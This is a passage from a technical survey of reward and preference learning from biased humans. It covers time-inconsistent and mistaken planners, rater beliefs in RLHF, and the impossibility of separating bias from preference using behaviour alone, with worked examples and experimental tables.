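The learner doesn't have to know $k$ or the person's type in advance. Evans and colleagues infer them together with the rewards, the person's beliefs and the noise level, starting from a uniform prior over each. They gave their model three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one taking the long way round to the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the walk to the café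 as noise. When 50 people saw the same walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This shows that people don't simply count choices, but it is weak evidence that the model recovers true preferences, because the split was nearly even and the walker was invented, so there was no right answer to check against.

The hyperbolic formula that Chan and colleagues use can't describe the Naive walker. It gives each state a single value no matter how far away the person is when she considers it, so she always does at the shop door what she planned to do there. Evans and colleagues produce the Naive walker's change of plan by making the value depend on the delay as well as the state.

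### False beliefs about how the world works

A person may also plan well but be wrong about what each action leads to. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, attributes departures from near-optimal behaviour to such mistaken beliefs about the environment's dynamics, and proposes a way to estimate those beliefs. In the Bellman update, the person's believed transition probabilities $\hat P$ replace the true probabilities $P$.

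Suppose each tap of a joystick moves a robot arm by 2 cm, but a new user believes it moves the arm by 1 cm. She wants to move a cup 10 cm and enters ten taps at once, so the cup moves 20 cm. A learner that assumes she understands the joystick infers that she wanted to move the cup 20 cm, while one that uses her believed dynamics $\hat P$ correctly infers 10 cm. To help her, the second learner must then plan with the true dynamics $P$ and enter five taps, because planning with $\hat P$ would repeat her mistake.

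The user will probably notice and adjust, and then no single $\hat P$ fits all her demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models people who improve in this way either as "no-regret", meaning that their average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour shrinks towards zero, or as gradually approaching Boltzmann choice. For each case, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward, or shows that such guarantees are impossible.

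False beliefs can also concern facts, such as the roadworks on the motorway in the earlier example. The walker who took the long way to the café may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of two such walks without telling them what the walker knew or liked. Participants judged false beliefs and ordinary preferences more plausible than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below both, because temptation explains a walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, as in the example where the café had to be worth between 8 and 12.

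### When a known bias helps the learner

That narrow range helps the learner once it knows that the person is biased. A rational walker who goes to the café shows only that she prefers it, whereas the Naive walker also shows roughly by how much. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of many biases.

The experiment used 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each at one of four levels, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew the simulated person's exact bias and made a full Bayesian update on up to 30 of her actions. Its score was the log loss, $-\log P(\text{true reward} \mid \text{behaviour})$, so lower was better. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner scored better than with a perfectly rational person. Optimism with $\omega = 3.16$ gave the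 best results, followed by the illusion of control with $n = 0.1$ and Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$. (An $n$ of 0.1 is the reverse of an illusion of control, because the person thinks her actions hardly affect what happens.) These are the best settings of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse.

The reason is that a rational person often does the same thing under several different rewards. In one grid world, she always takes a long detour around a hole to reach a large reward, whether or not there is a small reward nearby. A short-sighted person goes for the small reward when there is one, so her behaviour reveals whether she values it. Chan and colleagues measure this with the mutual information between reward and behaviour:

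$$I(\theta; \pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

Here $H(\theta)$ is the learner's initial uncertainty about the reward, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ is the average uncertainty remaining given the person's policy $\pi$.

They proved that this quantity can be zero for a rational person and as large as possible for a Boltzmann one. Suppose one action earns $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is, but a Boltzmann person takes the second with probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$. The same effect made noisier teachers useful for measuring the size of a gap, and it has the same practical limits here.

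The researchers also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Bayesian inference produced the log loss, and approximate maximum-likelihood inference produced the other two columns. A perfect result in the last column is 1.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of learned to true weights | Reward earned by using learned weights |
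|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely rewards, a learner with no observations has a log loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.386. The loss stayed near this value when the learner watched the driver who planned 7 steps ahead, because such drivers merged in much the same way under all four rewards. Drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. At 3 steps, the log loss was close to $\ln 2$, as if the learner had narrowed four candidates down to two. The maximum-likelihood figures are better than they would be in a real application, because the researchers started that search from the true weights.

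The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 10$ for people with other biases, the learner inferred rewards so poorly that it could have done better by keeping its prior. In the random environments, the prior gives each of the 64 rewards a probability of 1.6%, so the learner must often have given a high probability to a wrong one. In the grid world, for instance, a person walked to a nearby reward because she didn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

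This test disadvantages the Boltzmann model because the researchers fixed $\beta$ at a high value. Ghosal and colleagues found that calibrating or lowering $\beta$ removes much of the overconfidence, although it can't make the learner infer that the person prefers the café to doughnuts. Modelling the bias roughly also helped. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength beat the Boltzmann learner, as did one that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. All these results come from simulated people with one bias each, and someone had to tell the learner which kind to assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a learner could instead infer the bias from data.

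### Errors that persist from one day to the next

Another approach is to model the consistency of errors without naming their cause. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan consider someone who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. The Boltzmann model, given a known preference for short routes, still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each day's choice as a fresh draw. Their model instead puts the randomness on the whole policy:

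$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta J(\pi)\right)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. The person draws one policy and keeps it. What she does today is therefore evidence about her policy, and so about what she will do tomorrow.

Suppose we know the commuter's reward, the coast road is worse than the motorway by 2, and $\beta = 1$. Her policy is a single number $p$, the probability that she takes the coast road on any given day. If every $p$ is equally likely before we account for the reward, and $J$ is her average reward per trip, then each $p$ gets a weight of $e^{-2p}$. The table shows the predicted chance that she takes the coast road next time.

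| Coast-road trips so far, with no others | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 34% |
| 1 | 12% | 54% |
| 4 | 12% | 79% |

In realistic settings a policy covers a huge number of states, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. They train it, without human data, to produce policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. They then draw 50,000 policies, run each once, and train a second network on the results to predict a person's next action from what she has done so far.

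They tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing three kitchen layouts of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each recording lasted about three minutes (1,200 time steps). They scored the models by cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to what the person did. The Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing in any of the three layouts, while the policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on separate recordings of human play.

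Most of the recorded actions are players standing still, which explains part of that contrast. A version of the method with no information about the reward also scored well at first, mainly because it learned to predict that players would stay put. When the researchers removed those actions, this version did badly and the Boltzmann model improved. The policy distribution still beat the Boltzmann model but was slightly less accurate than the model trained on human play.

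Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners for the game and tested them with a simulated player that imitated recorded human play. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model in every layout. Surprisingly, partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't. The researchers suggest this may be because partners with memory are difficult to train.

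The reward was known in all of these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to later work. The commuter example shows how the policy distribution would change that inference. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the coast road is better by 2 or worse by 2. After four trips along the coast, a Boltzmann learner puts the odds that it is better at about 3,000 to 1. Under the policy distribution, the odds are 3.8 to 1, and no number of further identical trips can raise them above $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, which a Boltzmann learner reaches after a single trip. Repeated trips are mostly evidence of habit, so the learner needs to see the commuter in new situations.

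### What raters believe the AI can do

People's judgements of an AI system's behaviour depend on their beliefs about the system as well as about the world. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly. A rater who believes it does will prefer the short road, and a car that learns from that preference but drives imperfectly may fall off the cliff.

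Their model of this uses the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$. It is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, minus the expected total from following $\pi$ throughout. For two clips $x$ and $y$,

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\sum_{x} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{y} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)}$$

where $\pi$ is how the rater imagines the system will behave after training. This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with the reward shown in each clip replaced by an estimate of how good its actions are for this particular system. An earlier version assumed that raters imagine perfect behaviour.

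Dandekar and colleagues also bound the cost of a wrong belief. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, compared with the belief that would lead to the best trained policy. Then

$$J_{\text{trained}} \ge J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 could cause a loss of up to 10. The loss reaches 10 only if the system spends all its time in the misjudged state, and a refined version of the bound multiplies the loss by the share of time spent there. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between single steps and a system that stores a separate choice for every state and follows every preference. To cover several errors, the researchers replace $\delta$ with the largest one. This fails if the rater undervalues the best action and overvalues another in the same state, because the loss can then approach twice the bound.

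An experiment in a simulated grid world with cliffs varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the rater thought it did. The table shows the average total reward after training.

| Rater's belief about random moves | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
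| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with a rater who thought it never moved at random.

To find out whether real raters behave this way, the researchers asked people to compare pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious, to improve a self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The final analysis used 46 from each group and kept only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is picked at random from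 each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the one who gave the more cautious ratings. Neither group differed detectably from the control group.

The crash video also lowered participants' opinion of the car's skills, as judged by GPT-4 from their written comments, which fits the belief-based explanation. But a crash might also make people care more about safety in general, and we can't tell a changed belief from a changed preference using these videos.

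### What raters believe the AI did

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened, like those who mistook a robot hand in front of an object for a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching the feedback to what the rater believes she saw. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list the true features of a trajectory $\xi$, let $\epsilon(o)$ list the features the rater believes are present when she sees observation $o$, and let $R$ be her weights on the features. The true value and her feedback are then

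$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R, \qquad G_O(o) = \epsilon(o) \cdot R$$

If the learner knows $\epsilon$, it can solve the second equation for $R$ and use the result in the first.

One of their examples is a reviewer who scores code and misses a security hole. Suppose valid code is worth 2 to her and a hole is worth −5. She gives 2 to a valid program because she didn't notice its hole. If a learner assumes she sees everything, and has learned from other programs that validity is worth 2, it infers that holes are worth 0. A learner that accounts for what she missed can't infer anything about holes, because she has never knowingly scored one and her feedback fits any weight on them, even a positive one.

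If she also gives a score of −3 to a second valid program, which has a hole that she does notice, the learner that is given her beliefs recovers both weights exactly. For the other learner, the two programs have the same features but different scores, and a least-squares fit gives holes a weight of −2.5, half the true size. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the feedback determines the true values if the true features of every possible trajectory are linear combinations of the rater's beliefs about the observations. Some of her beliefs may be wrong, provided that the learner is told which.

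Nobody has a complete list of what a rater notices. Lang and Forré show that a substitute is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which seem to encode many human concepts linearly. A second, adapted model would represent the rater's beliefs, so it would have to miss the same security holes as the reviewer. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

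## Why behaviour alone cannot separate error from preference

If the kind of error a person makes is known, a learner can correct for it. Otherwise, the learner has to infer both the error and the reward from the same choices, which in general don't contain enough information to determine both.

### A bonus for length

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 but shorter, and the rater unwittingly adds a bonus $b$ to the longer answer. Under the Boltzmann model, her choices then depend on a gap of $1 - b$ instead of 1. At $\beta = 1$, a rater with no bonus picks A 73% of the time. With a bonus of 1.5, she picks it only 38% of the time, and a learner that doesn't account for the bonus infers that B is better by 0.5. More ratings make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion. Under its model, 100 ratings with 62 for B are about 500 billion times as likely if B is better by 0.5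 as they are if A is better by 1.

With a bonus of exactly 1, she picks each answer half the time, as does a rater who is indifferent between the two or one who answers at random.

Other comparisons can rule out some of these explanations. If she picks the better of two equally long answers 73% of the time, she isn't answering at random. By varying quality and length separately, the learner can also measure how much an extra hundred words raises an answer's chances. But it still can't tell whether she values the extra words or is misled by them, because her choices depend only on the sum of reward and bonus. (Length bias also occurs in real training data for language models.)

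### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases. Her policy is $\pi = p(R)$, and any pair that produces the same policy is compatible with her behaviour. They assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so more data can't help.

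For every reward function there is at least one compatible planner, namely the one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Suppose a rater makes no random mistakes and, in the comparisons we give her, always picks the longer answer. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Adds a bonus for length, then picks the best | Quality |
| Picks the best | Quality plus a large value for length |
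| Picks the longer answer whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she picks, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she picks, 0 for anything else |
| Reverses the sign of the reward, adds a bonus for length, then picks the best | Minus quality |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the third, fourth and fifth pairs degenerate and write them as $(p_\pi, 0)$, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, where $p_g$ is the greedy planner. The last pair overall, $(-p, -R)$, is the first with both signs flipped.

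Pairs that predict the same behaviour can still lead an AI system to act differently, because it uses the reward to decide what to do for the person. It would write good answers under the first pair, long ones under the second, and the worst ones it could under the last. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, by contrast, two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice.

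Without further assumptions, the system also can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Let $V$ be the total reward that its behaviour earns under $R$, and let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest totals possible. Its regret under $R$ is $V_{\max} - V$, and its regret under $-R$ is $V - V_{\min}$. These add up to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$, the worst regret possible under $R$, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

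### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their proof has four steps.

1. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$, which takes only a short extra piece of program.
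2. Build the degenerate pairs from $\pi$, which is also short. For example, one planner ignores its input and returns $\pi$, and one reward function checks whether an action matches $\pi$.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant $c$ more complex than the simplest pair, where $c$ is the length of those extra pieces.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts of any pair is short too, so $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ also differ in complexity by at most $c$.

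The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would need to know the true pair first.

This shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but not that the true pair is further from it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is, and they label this a conjecture. A pair that matches our judgements about a person has to specify how much of each choice was a mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to contain all such details, and we can't tell from the policy which of them are errors.

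One objection is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may consist of their true planner and reward. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain both, plus the extra pieces, and would be slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. The objection seems fair against the degenerate pairs, though nobody knows whether human behaviour has such a compact description. It is weaker against the sign-flipped pair, since "pick the lowest" is no longer than "pick the highest". It is also weak against the pair that treats length as a preference, because a term for length takes about as much space in the reward as in the planner.

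Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude those three pairs, but other pairs could divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

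### Why bias is a harder problem than noise

Random errors are less of a problem for this approach. Suppose a shopper values a bottle of wine at \$20, and her bids vary around that figure with a standard deviation of \$5. "\$20 plus noise" is a short description, and averaging the bids recovers the \$20.

Now suppose that before each bid she hears a random two-digit number, which pulls her bid a fifth of the way towards it. Her average bid rises to about \$26. The description "\$20 plus noise" now fits badly, and describing each bid takes on average about two more bits than it would if the learner knew about the pull. After enough bids, the simplest adequate description has to include the numbers she heard.

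A shopper who bids more for wine after hearing a high number may value the wine at \$20 and be swayed by the number, or she may really want the wine more after hearing it. Both descriptions contain the same formula, are about equally long and predict the same bids. A learner can leave noise unexplained, but it has to explain a bias, and it can do so equally well by putting the effect of the number in the planner or in the reward.

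The learner would treat most biases as preferences if we penalised complexity more heavily in the planner, and would treat complicated tastes in food or music as errors if we penalised it more heavily in the reward.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer the planner with only mild assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption doesn't exclude the sign-flipped pair, because someone who always maximises $R$ also always minimises $-R$. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward on some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

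Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When some rewards were known, they trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on 7,000 grid worlds. They then froze it and adjusted the rewards on 1,000 other grids until its output matched the behaviour there. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

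They tried this on twelve simulated people. One was optimal and five were biased: the Naive and Sophisticated types described earlier, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and one who underestimated it. The other six were the same people with Boltzmann noise. The score was the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of the optimal person's actions that each learner predicted after the researchers moved the walls.

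| Learner's planner | Reward, average of all twelve | Reward, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
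| Network learned with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network learned with neither assumption illustrates the impossibility result. It predicted the optimal person's actions better than any other learner, but its reward function was almost useless. The exact planner predicted the fewest actions correctly and recovered the best reward. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, so the prediction scores are only a rough guide, but they clearly don't show which learner has the right reward.

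Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. Much of the gain came from modelling the noise correctly, since each fixed assumption was wrong about noise for half of the twelve people. I estimate from the published scores that a learner would have averaged about 86% if it knew only whether each person was noisy and used that to choose between the two fixed networks. Learning the bias as well added about four percentage points when rewards were known and less than one when they were not.

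The exact planner also beat both learned networks on all five people who were biased but not noisy, even though it assumed they had no bias. The networks' imprecision did more harm than the wrong assumption. The exact planner could fail badly with noisy people, and it earned only 9% with the one who was noisy but unbiased. Shah and colleagues conclude that the idea needs better differentiable planners before it is practical. It would also need far less data, because no real person will provide thousands of demonstrations.

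### What extra assumptions can and cannot fix

Christiano observes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that treating people as imperfect optimisers does not show how to separate the good part of their decisions from the bad. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this separation requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions.

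Known rewards on some tasks are probably the most useful addition. Suppose the learner tests the rater on two pairs of answers, and in each pair it knows that one answer is better by 1. When the better answer is the shorter one, she picks it 38% of the time. When it is longer by the same amount, she picks it 92% of the time. The log-odds give

$$\beta(1 - b) = -0.5, \qquad \beta(1 + b) = 2.5$$

so $\beta = 1$ and $b = 1.5$. The learner now knows both her noise and her bias on these tasks, and can subtract the bonus from her other ratings. It doesn't know whether the bonus is the same there. Someone who is impressed by long explanations in arithmetic may prefer short poems.

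Assuming that biases are the same across tasks fills that gap only if the assumption is true, and Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases for different tasks. On its own, the assumption excludes planners that change arbitrarily from one situation to the next. It doesn't help with the length bonus, because a stable liking for long answers looks the same as a stable bias towards them. Asking for a one-line summary and checking whether the rater still prefers the longer one can reveal the bias only if we already know that length is a fault in a summary, so the test relies on a known reward.

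Assuming that people are near-optimal rules out the sign-flipped pair, because a person who consistently did the worst thing would be far from optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) makes this assumption precise: the learner has one optimal expert and knows a limit on how far each of the others falls short. For the length-biased rater alone, such a limit isn't enough to show whether A or B is better. Suppose the learner knows that she loses at most 0.7 per choice on average. She picks B 62% of the time, so A could be better by at most 1.12, or B by at most 1.85. That range includes the true reward, under which A is better by 1, but also many rewards that favour B. A tighter limit of 0.3 would exclude the true reward. In general, the more strongly a learner assumes that people are near-optimal, the more of their biases it will treat as preferences.

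Watching a person in several environments removes a different ambiguity, which exists even when the planner is known. Rawat and Rust explain that we can take any function $h$ of the state and change the rewards to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

without changing the person's behaviour. It is like paying a driver a bonus on entering each town and taking the same bonus back, with interest, when she leaves. The two rewards can lead to different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so observing her in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. The proof takes the planner as given. If the planner is unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann note, more environments don't necessarily help, because the sign-flipped pair fits in all of them.

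Error and preference are even harder to separate when people's beliefs are unknown. With ten states and two actions, behaviour provides ten independent probabilities, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain about 200 unknown numbers. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. This removes most of the unknowns, but it rules out drivers who wrongly believe there are roadworks. Another common assumption is that one action in each state has a known reward. If that reward is wrong, the other rewards can be wrong too, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

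In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) find that people's preferences are easier to identify from yes-or-no decisions when those decisions involve more uncertainty, even for some suboptimal decision makers. For instance, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20% must consider a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, her decisions would reveal nothing about that ratio. But if she reads every 20% risk as 40%, her true ratio is 1.5, and an observer who doesn't know about the misreading will still infer 4.

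### Asking again and asking for reasons

Asking each person the same question several times shows how random their individual answers are, which asking many people once does not. If raters disagree but each gives the same answer every time, they probably differ in taste or in some stable bias. If each rater's answer keeps changing, the randomness is within individual raters.

Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce a constant bias. With $N$ ratings from the rater whose bonus is 1.5, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is about $2.1/\sqrt{N}$. It falls from 0.21 after 100 ratings to 0.02 after 10,000, but the estimate is still wrong by 1.5. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives an error bound with the same structure for a learner whose beliefs about the hidden state are slightly wrong. One term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$,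 and another depends on the belief error and doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

We could also ask the rater whether length should count. If biased raters say no 80% of the time, and raters who value length say no 20% of the time, then a "no" moves even odds to 4 to 1 in favour of bias. This is useful evidence, but those two percentages are part of a human model, and we can't learn them from choices between answers. Formally, what people say is also behaviour, so the impossibility result still applies.

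People's judgements about their own mistakes are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. In other studies, question order affected what people said about their values. People also fail to notice some of their own biases, so the rater may sincerely deny that length affects her.

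How someone reaches a decision could provide evidence that the decision itself doesn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may suspect from Bob's confidence that he has a better hand and call because she wants him to win and feel flattered. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that she calculated her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. With a real person, we would first have to work out what the quantities in their brain represent.

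### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience, and how they disappear can help reveal a person's preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that a person who is learning can reveal differences between rewards that a person with a fixed policy can't. Wrongly assuming a fixed policy made inference worse. In most cases it was enough to model the person as learning, even with the wrong parameters for how she learned.

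How much an observer can infer depends on how the person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if we know only that someone is a no-regret learner, we can infer her best option but not, in general, how she values the others. Consider a driver who takes the coast road every day from the start. She has no regret if the coast road is worth 1 and the others 0, or if all the roads are equally good. Any estimate of her rewards must be far from at least one of these possibilities, however many days we watch her. An observer who only wants to choose well for her can still copy her previous choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is then at most one unit more than her own regret bound.

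The observer does much better if she makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach her true rewards. Her inferior choices then provide information, so the observer can recover the value of every option from how often she chooses each, given $\beta$ and a rule that fixes the average reward. If her own total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ choices, the observer's grows only slightly faster, roughly as $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so the average error per choice goes to zero. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) finds a corresponding trade-off between how much the person explores and how well an observer can estimate her rewards.

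The guarantee depends on her estimates approaching the truth. If a rater's estimates instead settle on quality plus a bonus for length, the same method will recover the bonus along with the quality. Observing people as they learn therefore helps with mistakes they eventually correct, but not with stable biases.

### Changing what the person experiences

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who learns from experience but misperceives it. She repeatedly chooses among options, each of which succeeds with some probability $\mu$. She recognises a success as a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for one with probability $v$, so an option appears to succeed with probability

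$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

With $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0.25$, options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time appear to the biased person to succeed 45% and 35% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really succeed 45% and 35% of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs and learns in the same way, will make the same choices with the same probabilities. An observer who sees only the choices can't do better than guessing which person made them. In simulations, several classifiers were right 50% of the time, as the proof implies.

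Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making an option fail several times in a row. This can expose confirmation bias, modelled here as a tendency to see failures as successes that grows with the person's trust in the option. An unbiased person gives up on the failing option, while one with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could reliably tell the two apart after 16 rounds if it forced the person to stay with the option, and after 27 if it didn't.

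The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. If $v = 0$, the person misses some successes but recognises every failure, so she reacts to the forced failures as the unbiased person does. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work when $v > 0$. They also consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They suggest that experiments with real people use low-stakes tasks, consent and counter-evidence that participants can verify.

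## How much a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

No human model will ever match people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that misspecification may be manageable if it does, but may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. The paper reaches a mostly pessimistic answer, while *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is mostly hopeful.

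### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues compare a person's true policy $\pi^*$ with the learner's estimate of it, $\tilde\pi$. For any reward parameters $\theta$, $\pi^*(a \mid s; \theta)$ is the probability that the person would take action $a$ in state $s$ if those were her parameters. She acts on her true parameters $\theta^*$, and the learner picks the $\tilde\theta$ that makes her actions most probable under $\tilde\pi$. To avoid ambiguity, Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the correct human model would find exactly one best reward, the true one.

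The error in the reward is the squared distance $\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$. The error in the human model is a KL divergence, averaged over the states that the person visits (their distribution is $w^*$):

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right]$$

Both policies use the true parameters here, so nobody can calculate $D$ from behaviour alone.

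Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1, and a rater with $\beta = 1$ adds a bonus of 0.5 to B because it is longer. She picks A 62% of the time. Given the true reward, the learner's Boltzmann model predicts 73%, which makes $D$ about 0.028. The learner infers a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, so the squared error in the reward is 0.25.

### A small model error that ruins the inference

The negative theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. It measures model error by the largest KL divergence over all states and rewards, which is stricter than $D$. Hong and colleagues prove that for any human model, any finite record of choices and any limit $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a possible person whose divergence from the model is below $\varepsilon$ but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible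 between any two rewards in the hypothesis space. Every recorded action is the one with the highest probability density under the person's true policy, so the result doesn't rely on an unlucky record.

The proof constructs such a person. It starts with someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts and gives her a true reward far from the one the learner will infer. Then, for that reward only, it raises the probability density to a high peak in a tiny interval around each recorded action. The recorded actions now fit her true reward very well, but the learner's model doesn't include the peaks, so the learner infers the same wrong reward as before. The intervals can be as narrow as we like, so the peaks add almost nothing to the divergence.

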